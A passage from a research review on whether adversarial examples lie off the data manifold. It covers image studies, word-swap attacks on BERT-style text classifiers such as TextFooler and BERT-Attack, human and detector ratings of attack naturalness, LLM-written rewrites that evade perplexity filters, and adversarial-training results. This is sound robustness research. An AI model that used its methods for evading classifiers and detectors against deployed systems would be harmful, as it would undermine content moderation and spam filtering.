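The worked example assumes that the attacker leaves the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this assumption on images, including a set whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. A known program drew every image, so they could search for the nearest image it could draw. For handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, they instead trained image generators to approximate the manifold of each class. They varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 to get classifiers that generalised well or badly, and trained five networks at each size.

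Their ordinary attack followed the classifier's gradient and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the typeface images, the nearest point on the manifold to an adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at close to a right angle. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image using its 50 nearest neighbours.

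They also gave a theoretical reason. A well-trained classifier has a low, nearly constant loss across real images near the original, so the loss can rise quickly only in directions that lead away from real images.

A second attack changed the input to the image generator instead of the pixels, much as Zhao and colleagues had done for sentences:

$$\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\; L\bigl(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\bigr)$$

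Here $z$ is the code from which the generator $\mathrm{dec}$ produces the original image, $\zeta$ is a change to that code, and $\eta$ limits the size of the change. The result is another image that the generator can produce, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail. Stutz and colleagues counted such an image as an adversarial example only if its original label was still the most probable one. To ensure this, they used a separate generator for each class. These examples were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

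As the number of training images grew, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together. The ordinary attack's success rate hardly changed as test error fell. This matches the worked example, where $b$ determines errors on real inputs and $c$ determines how far a perpendicular attack has to move an input.

Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalisation errors. This is partly true by definition, since a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong is the kind of error a test set measures. Less obviously, a learned generator came close enough to the real manifold that on-manifold adversarial error and test error rose and fell together. The relationship was weaker for images of clothing, where the generated images were less like the classifier's real errors.

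Training on the on-manifold examples improved accuracy on ordinary test images, especially when there were few training images. This parallels the claim that fluent examples help clean accuracy. The gain was large for typefaces, still significant for handwriting, and small for clothing, shrinking as the manifold became harder to approximate. Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain on clothing by replacing the generator with transformations known to preserve the label, such as small rotations and shifts. Searching for the transformations that most confused the classifier worked better than applying transformations at random.

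Training on ordinary, off-manifold adversarial examples made the networks more robust but lowered their clean accuracy, which the worked example predicts should not change. The networks needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much training data to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues explained that the network has to learn the attack's noise patterns as well as the task. In the two-coordinate model, these don't compete, because setting $c$ correctly doesn't interfere with $b$. A real network, however, has to fit examples on and off the manifold with shared parameters and limited data. The image results still support the claim that networks learn different things from the two kinds of example.

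### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that the boundary runs very close and almost parallel to the manifold, rather than crossing it once in a straight line as in the worked example. In their model, training first pulls the boundary towards the manifold, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes on the correct side of each group of training images. An attacker then needs only a small step perpendicular to the manifold to cross the boundary.

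In this model, adversarial training mostly deepens the dimples. Suppose the original images are a distance $\epsilon$ from the boundary and the adversarial ones are $\epsilon$ beyond it. The boundary then has to move outward by about $2\epsilon$ to put the adversarial images back on the correct side. Deeper dimples require sharper turns between neighboring images of different classes. Shamir and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy may fall because the boundary can miss small groups of images at these turns. The change is mainly perpendicular to the manifold, but it can still affect how real images are classified.

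To test the model, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then reconstructs the image. They split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The table gives the length of the whole perturbation divided by the length of the part along the manifold, so a higher number means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular. The last column gives the share of the attack's effect on the classifier's scores that came from the part along the manifold.

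| Images | Ratio expected for a random direction | Ratio measured for the attack | Effect from the part along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 3.68 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% |

Nearly all of the effect came from the perpendicular part, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is already almost perpendicular to any thin surface. The attack was closer to perpendicular than a random direction only on CIFAR-10. If the classifier responds linearly to small changes and the attack follows the gradient, each part's share of the effect should equal its share of the attack's squared length. For the part along the manifold, that is about 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the measured figures. The classifiers may therefore be about as sensitive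 to a typical direction along the manifold as to a perpendicular one, and the perpendicular part may have more effect only because there are far more perpendicular directions.

The number of directions may be enough for the training argument. Shamir and colleagues found that an attack forced to stay along the manifold had to travel 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as an unrestricted attack, while one forced to stay perpendicular to the manifold had to travel only 1 to 3% farther than the unrestricted attack. Unless constrained, an attack on images will therefore usually find off-manifold examples.

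### Perturbations that carry information

So far, the off-manifold directions have been useless for classifying real inputs. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns an attack exploits often help classify real images, even though people can't see them. They called these patterns non-robust features because a small perturbation can reverse them.

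In their main experiment, they took each training image, chose a target class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until a trained network put it in that class. They then labeled the image with the target class, so an image that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they chose the target according to the original class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on these images still reached 43.7%.

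The perturbations must therefore have contained something also useful on real images. The worked example shows what this would mean for adversarial training. Suppose positive sentences have $x_2=0.1$ and negative ones have $x_2=-0.1$, and the classifier has $b=0$ and $c=10$. A positive sentence with $x_1=-0.5$ gets a score of $-0.5+1=0.5$, which is correct only because of the second coordinate. An attacker takes another positive sentence, with $x_1=0.5$, and moves its $x_2$ from 0.1 to $-0.1$, which lowers its score from 1.5 to $-0.5$. To correct this by changing $c$, training has to lower it below 5, but the classifier then gets the first sentence wrong.

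On this view, adversarial training with correct labels lowers clean accuracy because it teaches the classifier to ignore a useful but fragile signal. Ilyas and colleagues noted that this trade-off isn't inevitable, and described data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but only robust training finds it. They also acknowledged that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. Preetum Nakkiran had built perturbations from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images.

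Shamir and colleagues explained the same experiment geometrically. In their account, the perturbations shift every training image a short way across the old boundary, and the new labels match the side where each image lands. A new network that fits the shifted images ends up with a boundary close to the old one, so it labels many real images correctly. They presented this as an alternative that doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation from features. The two accounts differ on how adversarial training works. Ilyas and colleagues say it changes which features a network uses, while Shamir and colleagues say it leaves the boundary much as it was and deepens the dimples. Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy under both accounts, so a drop doesn't show which is right.

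### What carries over to text

The image results depend on the attacker being able to take a very small step in any direction. A word swap instead moves the embedding by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, so it need not leave the manifold at a right angle. The edited text might land on the manifold, near it or far from it, and finding out requires measuring distances in the text models.

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea by building a defence on it. They trained a generator to imitate a language model's embeddings of natural text. Before classifying a new text, their system replaces the text's embedding with the nearest of a set of samples from the generator. In the flat example, this would amount to setting $x_2$ to zero. If the attack works by pushing embeddings off the manifold, the replacement should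 undo much of the damage with little loss of accuracy on clean text.

With BERT on news articles, the defence raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from 27.9% to 50.0%, and clean accuracy barely changed, from 94.39% to 94.29%. On film reviews, robust accuracy under the same attack rose from 2.3% to 44.2%. These gains fit the off-manifold account, but the system also samples at random each time it classifies a text, so the scores an attacker sees are noisy. That noise alone could make a black-box attack harder. Even with the defence, robust accuracy on news was 44 points below clean accuracy. The remaining errors could come from an imperfect generator or from edited texts whose embeddings are on the manifold.

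The training result of Stutz and colleagues is harder to reproduce in text, because no known program generates all real sentences and keeps their labels fixed. A language model can stand in for the image generator, but the correct label may then change, as it did in some of MHA's sentence pairs. The success of Stutz and colleagues with known transformations suggests starting from rewritings that people know preserve the label, such as certain changes of word order, and searching among them for ones that fool the classifier. The resulting examples would be less varied, but their labels would be more likely to be correct, which is a good trade for examples on the manifold by the reasoning in the worked example.

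### Whether text embeddings form a manifold

Text embeddings also may not form a manifold in the mathematical sense. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this for tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input, by counting how many other tokens lie within a given distance of each one. On a flat sheet, the count grows with the square of the distance, and on a surface with more dimensions it grows with a higher power. The rate of growth therefore gives the dimension around the token. If that dimension changes abruptly as the distance grows, the token's surroundings don't look like a smooth, gently curved surface.

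Robinson and colleagues' test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and at 33 to 54 tokens in each of the other three models they tested. That is only about one token in a thousand, but passing the test doesn't show that the space around a token is smooth. The estimated dimension at short distances also varied, from 20 or less for a quarter of GPT-2's tokens to 531 or more for another quarter, whereas a single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. A surface that bends very sharply could still fit the data, and Robinson and colleagues noted that their test depends on an estimate of how sharp the bends may be.

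Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the beginning of a word. A misspelled word usually has no token of its own, so the model represents it with fragments. Misspellings from character attacks might therefore land in irregular regions more often than synonyms do, although Robinson and colleagues didn't test this.

Token embeddings are only the input to a language model, and later layers combine them with their context. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) studied the vectors in these later layers in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These vectors occupied only 1 to 3% of the available dimensions, and their curvature was consistent with a smooth surface. This result is in tension with Robinson and colleagues' argument that context can't reliably remove irregularities from sequences of tokens. It doesn't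 directly contradict that argument, because Robinson and colleagues treated a sequence as a list of separately embedded tokens, while Mabrok measured the vectors that a model computes from the whole context.

Other papers take intermediate positions. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that one model's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens has a much lower dimension than random vectors would, but that the model's internal states reach points that match no token. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that embeddings lie near one or a few low-dimensional surfaces only within small neighborhoods of related meaning.

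The argument about training holds even without a single smooth manifold, as long as real texts leave some directions unused and the classifier can change its answers along those directions without changing them elsewhere. Low dimension helps meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet if the surface consists of separate pieces. Suppose film reviews lie on $x_2=0$, restaurant reviews lie on $x_2=0.5\,x_1$, and one classifier with $b=0.2$ handles both. Training on a garbled film review lowers $c$, which changes no label among film reviews but moves the boundary for restaurant reviews from $-0.133$ towards $-0.2$. A more flexible network could treat the two groups separately, but only if its training data included enough restaurant reviews to keep their boundary in place.

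## Measuring how unnatural adversarial texts are

The off-manifold argument is an inference from how a text reads to where its vector lies, so checking it requires measuring the two separately. Researchers have asked people to rate adversarial texts, trained detectors to recognise them, and measured how far their embeddings lie from those of real text. Readers can judge a text's wording, meaning and correct label, but not where its vector lies. A detector may pick up any trait that separates edited from unedited text, including traits no reader would notice.

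### What readers notice

Morris and colleagues showed people original reviews beside edited ones and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Earlier studies had often asked only whether the two texts were similar, and a reader might say yes even when a one-word difference changes the meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both well below the proposed minimum of 4.

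TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is unnatural English and no longer reads as praise. It also turned "great character interaction" into "gargantuan character interaction". No reviewer would write that, though a reader can probably still tell that it is praise.

A grammar checker gave the opposite ranking of the two attacks. It found more errors after editing than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. An indefinite article before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the edited versions.

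Morris and colleagues used ratings like these to set the limits for a stricter version of TextFooler, whose edits must also pass a grammar checker. They tightened the limits until readers agreed, on average, that the edits kept the meaning. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and set the minimum for whole sentences to 0.98. When people tried to tell edited one-sentence film reviews from real ones, they were right 69.2% of the time with the original attack and 58.8% with the stricter one, which is not far above guessing. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20% on all five datasets, including a fall from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

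Grammar accounts for little of the fall in the success rate, so the fall does not prove that the attack depends on bad English. Removing only the grammar checker raised the success rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to just 11.6%, while removing the word-similarity limit raised it to 52.9%. Most of the lost attacks had used replacements that were not similar enough to the original word, so a greater worry than bad grammar in using them as training data is that some have the wrong label. However, the limit probably also rejects some good synonyms.

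Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks that swap words. Each person read five edited and five original reviews of at most 50 words, in random order. Readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the originals. Since half the texts were edited, readers were right about 69% of the time, almost the same figure that Morris and colleagues had found with far fewer judges. Their suspicion of one original in five also suggests that real reviews contain plenty of odd writing.

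The survey shows clearly that naturalness and label preservation can come apart. Readers gave the original label to 88.8% of unedited texts but only 71.9% of edited ones, and the attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Texts that readers suspected | Texts that readers gave the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 46.5% | 84.2% |
| BAE (takes replacements from BERT) | 50.6% | 55.4% |
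| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% |
| PSO (searches with a swarm of candidates) | 68.5% | 63.5% |

Readers found BAE's texts less suspicious than TextFooler's, but they agreed with the supposed labels of BAE's texts only slightly more often than chance. An experimenter who chose training data by naturalness alone would prefer BAE and get far more mislabelled examples than with TextFooler.

Unclear meaning seems to be a large part of what makes a text suspicious. Readers suspected 86.8% of the edited texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". The result for grammar is harder to interpret. Suspicion was 73.0% where the answer about grammar was "no" and 44.6% where it was "yes", from which Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that grammatical errors did not make readers more suspicious. But their questionnaire asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules.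 If the answers refer to that question, readers were more suspicious of texts with errors, as one would expect.

Averages like these also depend on how heavily the attacks edited the texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across levels of editing, up to 40% of the words, and respondents were more suspicious of texts with more changes. An attack that usually needs to change only a word or two would look more natural in practice than in their survey.

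People might be able to make the same kind of edit less noticeably than programs do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to replace single words in film reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's response after every change. They fooled it on 48.8% of 170 reviews, but other people judged that only 58% of the successful edits kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler. So the workers produced a valid adversarial example for only a little over a quarter of the reviews.

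Among the edits that kept the sentiment, the human ones were not clearly more natural than the automatic ones. On a five-point scale, the average naturalness rating fell by 0.50 for human edits and 0.67 for TextFooler's, a difference that was not statistically significant. There were fewer than 50 valid human edits, so Mozes and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference. Still, some of the oddness probably comes from the task, because a person who changes one word in a sentence would normally adjust the words around it, and the rules forbade inserting or deleting anything.

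### What a trained detector learns

Surveying readers is too slow to do at every step of an attack. In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) instead trained a BERT classifier to judge texts. It returns an "anomaly score", the estimated probability that a text is adversarial.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each dataset and each attack, in two stages. The detector first learned to separate original texts from copies with the kind of edit the attack makes, whether or not the edit fooled a classifier. It then learned to separate originals from successful adversarial examples.

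The detector gave a score of 0.3% to a film review's sentence praising a movie that "closely matched the spirit of a man and his work". It gave 98.7% to TextFooler's version, "closely confronted the esprit of a fella and his cooperate", which readers would also find less natural.

They next reran three attacks and accepted an edited text only if its anomaly score was below 50%. The success rates against BERT, in percent, were as follows:

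| Attack | Short film reviews, no limit | Short film reviews, with limit | Long film reviews, no limit | Long film reviews, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 82.2 | 8.5 | 74.2 | 23.2 |
| TextFooler | 80.5 | 35.2 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 84.7 | 13.9 | 87.5 | 18.9 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that most adversarial texts are unnatural and that language models are more robust than the usual attack success rates suggest. The table shows that the detectors recognise most of the texts these attacks produce. But the training data don't establish that those texts are unnatural, because the labels recorded only whether a program had edited a text. A synonym swap that read well was labelled an anomaly, just as "his cooperate" was.

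SCPN, the paraphrase network of Iyyer and colleagues, is a useful test because it rewrites whole sentences instead of replacing individual words. On short film reviews, the detector caught 94.5% of SCPN's paraphrases, 80.2% of TextFooler's texts and 72.6% of BERT-Attack's, while wrongly flagging about 4% of the originals. SCPN's higher rate could mean that its text is the least natural of the three, since its sentences can be stiff. But SCPN probably also leaves regular patterns in word order and word choice, because a single network rewrites every sentence to fit a set of templates, and a classifier trained on thousands of its outputs would find those patterns.

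One SCPN paraphrase, "There's rarely a film of a man and his job," passed with a score of 0.4%, although it lost the praise in the original sentence about the spirit of a man and his work. So a low score doesn't guarantee that an edit kept the label either.

Wang and colleagues did not report two experiments that would help distinguish unnaturalness from traces of the generator. One is to train the detector on some attacks and test it on others, and the other is to have people rate texts with high and low scores.

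A trained judge can also mistake unnatural text for natural text. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tried a BERT model trained to predict whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable, and found that it rated word salad from one attack as very acceptable. The model had presumably seen nothing like that word salad in training, and a detector trained on one attack's output could be just as unreliable on a new kind of text. They replaced the acceptability model with a score based on the probability that a language model gives the sentence, which agreed well with human ratings of fluency.

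### Distance from a learned manifold

Neither readers nor these detectors measure what the off-manifold argument is about, which is the position of a text in the classifier's vector space. Nguyen and Luu measured it with the generator $G$ from their defence. Its inputs are a random vector $z$ and a code $c$ that selects one of several separate clusters. For a text with embedding $t$, a second network chooses the cluster $c_t$, and $z^{*}$ is the sampled vector whose output lands closest to $t$. The distance is

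$$d_G(t)=\lVert t-\hat t\,\rVert_2,\qquad \hat t=G(z^{*},c_t)$$

In the flat two-coordinate example, real sentences lie on the horizontal axis. The manifold point nearest to the garbled text at $(1,-2)$ is $(1,0)$, so the text's distance from the manifold is 2.

A distance is meaningful only when compared with distances measured using the same model and the same generator. On film reviews, the average was 3.1 for BERT, but 4.7 and 17.7 for two other pretrained language models, XLNet and RoBERTa. BERT's average rose to 3.7 with a different generator, which assumed one connected manifold instead of separate clusters.

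Nguyen and Luu compared three versions of film reviews that the generator had not seen: the originals, versions edited by BERT-Attack, and versions in which randomly chosen words were replaced with synonyms at the same average rate. With all three language models, BERT-Attack's texts lay clearly farther from the manifold than the originals, while the texts with random swaps had almost the same distribution of distances as the originals. Nguyen and Luu published these distributions only as curves, so it is hard to tell how many individual texts overlapped.

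Random synonym swaps can read very badly. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a line in a review of the film *Enough* changed from "You wonder why enough wasn't just a music video" to "You doubt why full wasn't only a music video". If Nguyen and Luu's random swaps were similar, they made no sense to a reader, even though the model handled them like ordinary text. Nobody rated them for fluency, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one. BERT-Attack chooses words to which BERT assigns a high probability in context, and random choice seems unlikely to produce smoother sentences.

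Odd wording and off-manifold embeddings are therefore different things. Zhang and colleagues' first premise, that unfluent adversarial examples lie off the manifold, is half right. The adversarial texts in this test did lie off it, but odd wording alone doesn't seem to explain why.

The attack's search may itself have moved the adversarial texts away from real ones. An attack chooses edits by their effect on the classifier and stops as soon as the prediction changes. The classifier makes that prediction from the same embedding that Nguyen and Luu measured, where positive and negative reviews should form separate clusters with few real texts between them. A text that has just crossed the decision boundary would land in that gap, however well it read. Random swaps rarely change the prediction, so texts edited that way would stay in their cluster. If so, the distance partly reflects whether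 the attack succeeded.

One way to test this would be to measure real reviews that the classifier only just gets right or wrong. Another would be to measure random swaps that happen to fool it. The existing comparison matched the share of words changed, but not which words changed or where the replacements came from, and either difference could also matter.

If the search is responsible, the case for training on fluent examples is weaker. A fluent adversarial example also has to cross the decision boundary, so it might land in the same gap as an awkward one, rather than among real sentences as Zhang and colleagues assumed.

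### One attack, several verdicts

TextFooler appears in nearly all of these studies, and its reputation changes from one to the next.

| Study | Compared with | How TextFooler came out |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | HotFlip and one other attack, in human ratings | Best overall, and in one setting slightly more fluent than the originals |
| Morris and colleagues | Its own stricter version | The low-quality attack, easier to spot and worse at keeping the meaning |
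| Mozes and colleagues | Human edits and three other attacks | Kept the sentiment most often, but lost the most naturalness |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Eight other word-swapping attacks | About average for suspicion, third best for keeping the label |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, under the anomaly limit | Kept the highest success rate |

Some of this comes from which attacks TextFooler is compared with. It looks good beside attacks that lose the text's original meaning to fool the classifier, but poor beside a version of itself whose output has to pass a grammar check.

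The settings also differed. Xu and colleagues let TextFooler change at most seven words, and they collected the ratings that favoured it most at a setting where the classifier was still about 70% accurate. Most of those texts had not needed a very damaging edit. Morris and colleagues let the attack run until it fooled BERT on at least 85% of the reviews, including hard cases where only a drastic edit works.

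Text length probably adds to the difference. TextFooler changed 18.9% of the words in the one-sentence film reviews that Morris and colleagues used. In the longer reviews that Mozes and colleagues used, it changed only 8.4% of the words in its valid examples, and a few strange words are easier to overlook in a long paragraph.

Two training experiments may therefore use much the same kind of text, even if one treats TextFooler as its realistic attack and the other treats it as its unrealistic attack. Comparing their results requires checking the limits each experiment places on TextFooler, the length of the texts, and the other attack it compares TextFooler with.

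### Attacks written by language models

The word-swapping attacks above edit existing text. A language model can instead write new text, which avoids most of the usual signs of tampering.

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) keeps the first half of a text and uses GPT-2 to write a new second half. On one dataset, the resulting texts had an average perplexity of 25.95, against 194.32 for PWWS and 1,280.94 for BERT-Attack. Text from a language model is bound to have low perplexity under a similar model, so the human ratings are better evidence. Four people rated 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets on a five-point scale, and found the adversarial texts slightly more natural than the originals, at 4.11 against 3.93 and 3.87 against 3.64. But the originals were informal internet messages, often ungrammatical, so their naturalness was easy to match.

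The raters labeled the adversarial texts correctly nearly as often as the originals, 82% against 84% on one dataset and 94% against 97% on the other. They rated how well the meaning was preserved at 3.84 and 3.82. These ratings are better than TextFooler's 3.28 in the earlier survey, though the raters, texts and exact questions were different.

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used the larger models GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to rewrite whole messages. They then tested the successful rewrites against a filter that rejects text of unusually high perplexity. The filter, set to reject 1% of ordinary messages, missed 77% to 100% of these rewrites, depending on the dataset and model. By this measure the rewrites were hard to distinguish from ordinary writing, though the researchers didn't collect human ratings of naturalness. Both models are now well behind the best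 available, and newer ones can presumably write at least as smoothly.

The correct labels of these rewrites are less certain. Sultana and colleagues read through their examples and noticed that rewritten hateful or toxic comments often seemed less aggressive than the originals. A classifier that no longer labels such a comment toxic may be right. Some rewritten spam kept only fragments of the original message, yet the language model that checked similarity still gave it a high score.

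Neither paper measured how far its texts lay from a manifold of real embeddings. The off-manifold argument requires these texts to lie among real ones in a classifier's vector space, and their fluency alone doesn't show whether they do.

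## Retraining experiments that compare natural and unnatural examples

A clean test of the off-manifold argument would train one copy of a classifier on natural adversarial examples and another on unnatural ones, with equal numbers of examples and equally reliable labels. It would then test both copies on ordinary text and against an attack that supplied none of the training data. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions, but they fall short in different ways, so comparing them is more informative than any one alone.

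### Misspellings against synonyms

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether unrealistic examples that take little computation to generate can protect a classifier against realistic attacks. They trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on one-sentence film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, tweets labeled offensive or not, and AG News articles labeled by topic. Each model trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) on ordinary text, then for four epochs on adversarial texts only, which either DeepWordBug or TextFooler generated anew for each epoch. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary text and under two attacks.

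| Data | Adversarial training | Clean | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | None | 83.68 | 5.49 | 12.22 |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.40 | 9.34 | 19.57 |
| | TextFooler | 80.49 | 17.72 | 27.51 |
| Tweet Offensive | None | 81.04 | 11.56 | 18.45 |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.11 | 19.20 | 28.01 |
| | TextFooler | 78.47 | 43.21 | 44.95 |
| AG News | None | 89.60 | 16.07 | 32.37 |
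| | DeepWordBug | 89.80 | 17.29 | 39.87 |
| | TextFooler | 89.90 | 26.14 | 45.72 |

The PWWS column is the fairer comparison because neither training set came from PWWS. Training on misspellings raised accuracy under PWWS by 7 to 10 points, which is 36% to 56% of the gain from training on TextFooler's texts. Under TextFooler, the share was only 12% to 31%.

Misspelt texts are faster to generate, at about 0.15 seconds each against 0.7 for TextFooler's, so a trainer could use several times as many for the same computing time. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried this by training on DeepWordBug's misspelt texts for up to 20 epochs. Accuracy under attack fluctuated but never matched the level reached after five epochs with TextFooler.

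This seems to fit the off-manifold argument, since the unnatural examples gave only a little protection against the other attacks, but the similarity between TextFooler and PWWS could also explain it. Both replace words with synonyms, so a classifier trained on TextFooler's texts has seen many uncommon synonyms with their correct labels, and some of them will turn up again in PWWS's attacks. A classifier trained on DeepWordBug's texts has seen misspelt words instead. The result could be the same even if TextFooler's sentences read as badly as DeepWordBug's.

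TextFooler's examples may not read much better than DeepWordBug's. Dyrmishi and colleagues called TextFooler realistic because synonym attacks are supposed to meet the four constraints set out by Morris and colleagues. Dyrmishi's team checked this with a proofreading program, which filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and only 7.31% of TextFooler's. This shows the program catches misspellings, but readers in later surveys were also suspicious of most of TextFooler's texts. The experiment therefore compares misspelt text with oddly worded text.

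The clean accuracies don't fit the argument well. TextFooler training lowered accuracy by about 3 points on both film reviews and tweets, although fluent examples are supposed to raise it. DeepWordBug training left it almost unchanged on reviews and news but lowered it by nearly 4 points on tweets. Dyrmishi and colleagues described the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is fair for news but not for tweets. The training mix may be responsible, because the last four epochs contained no ordinary sentences, which move the boundary back to where it belongs in the two-coordinate example.

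They also didn't attack the retrained models with DeepWordBug or any other misspelling attack, so they didn't test the prediction that unnatural examples protect well against the same kind of attack.

### Where the examples landed

To explain the gap, Dyrmishi and colleagues looked at the last-layer embeddings of the classifier before adversarial training. In a two-dimensional projection of the film reviews, the adversarial texts from both attacks generally lay between the clusters of positive and negative reviews. DeepWordBug's texts bunched in a few places, while TextFooler's spread along the boundary.

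They also measured the direction and size of each attack's edits. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' movements of the same text averaged 0.89 on the film reviews and 0.92 on the tweets, so DeepWordBug's misspellings and TextFooler's synonym swaps moved a text in nearly the same direction. They measured size by dividing the distance an attack moved a text by the distance from that text to the nearest correctly classified real text of the other class. This ratio averaged 0.90 for DeepWordBug and 0.84 for TextFooler on reviews, and 0.78 and 0.80 on tweets.

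Their explanation is that misspellings help somewhat because they move texts in the right direction by about the right distance, but help less than synonyms because they cover less of the space. The evidence for direction and distance is good, but the evidence for coverage is weaker because their measure of spread sums the distances from each adversarial text to the center of its group instead of averaging them. An attack that succeeds more often therefore scores higher even if its texts are no more scattered. By this measure, TextFooler's spread was 72% larger for positive reviews but only 6% larger for inoffensive tweets.

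These measurements fit poorly with the drawing by Zhang and colleagues, which places unfluent examples off the manifold and fluent ones on it. In the measurements, both kinds fell in the same gap between the classes. This would be expected if a text's position depends more on the search for an error than on the text's wording.

The same paper includes two tasks without text, and their results suggest that similarity between the training edits and the test edits predicts whether training works better than realism does. On network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack changed features in ways impossible in real traffic. Training on its examples raised accuracy under a realistic attack from 0%, 71% and 85% on the three datasets to 100% on all of them. On malware files, training on unrealistic examples left accuracy under a realistic attack within a point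 of 76%, while training on realistic examples raised it to 95%. The cosine similarity between realistic and unrealistic edits was 0.88 or more for botnets but only 0.39 for malware. This is only a pattern across three domains, including text.

### Word swaps of different quality

Comparing two attacks that both replace words avoids the confound of comparing misspellings with synonyms. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, compared HotFlip and TextFooler on about 407,000 short Yelp reviews. They used a version of HotFlip that replaces whole words, often with unrelated ones. For example, it changed "hard to deal with" to "ginko to deal with", while TextFooler changed it to "tough to deal with". Human judges found TextFooler's texts more natural and closer in meaning to the originals.

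Xu and colleagues compared the two attacks on unusually equal terms. They tuned both to lower a recurrent network's accuracy from 96.8% to about 75%, and for each attack they added one adversarial text per training text. They then attacked the retrained classifiers with four methods, including TYC, which produces nearly unreadable text, and a text generator of their own. The figures are accuracies in percent.

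| Test | No adversarial training | HotFlip examples | TextFooler examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| TYC | 75.3 | 69.5 | 73.1 |
| HotFlip | 75.3 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| TextFooler | 73.6 | 66.4 | 74.5 |
| Their own generator | 74.0 | 83.2 | 86.3 |

The more natural examples did better in every row, which is the most direct support in these experiments for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. Their explanation fits the results less well. If the classifier learned only about a region off the manifold from HotFlip's examples, it should at least have been protected against HotFlip, but its accuracy under HotFlip fell by 14 points. If the examples had become outdated, that would explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss that large.

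Xu and colleagues suspected that low-quality examples had added noise to the training. That seems plausible, because an attack replaces the words that matter most to the prediction. If "ginko" replaces the word that made a review negative, the text keeps its label but loses the evidence for it, and the classifier has to fit the label to the remaining words. If this explanation is right, a fluent replacement that lost the same meaning would do just as much damage.

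A classifier that Xu and colleagues trained together with their generator did better than both of these. It reached 97.2% accuracy on ordinary reviews and 97.1% under HotFlip, but gained only 1 to 3 points against TYC and TextFooler. The generator kept changing along with the classifier, so its examples always targeted the current version, and that may have mattered more than how natural they were.

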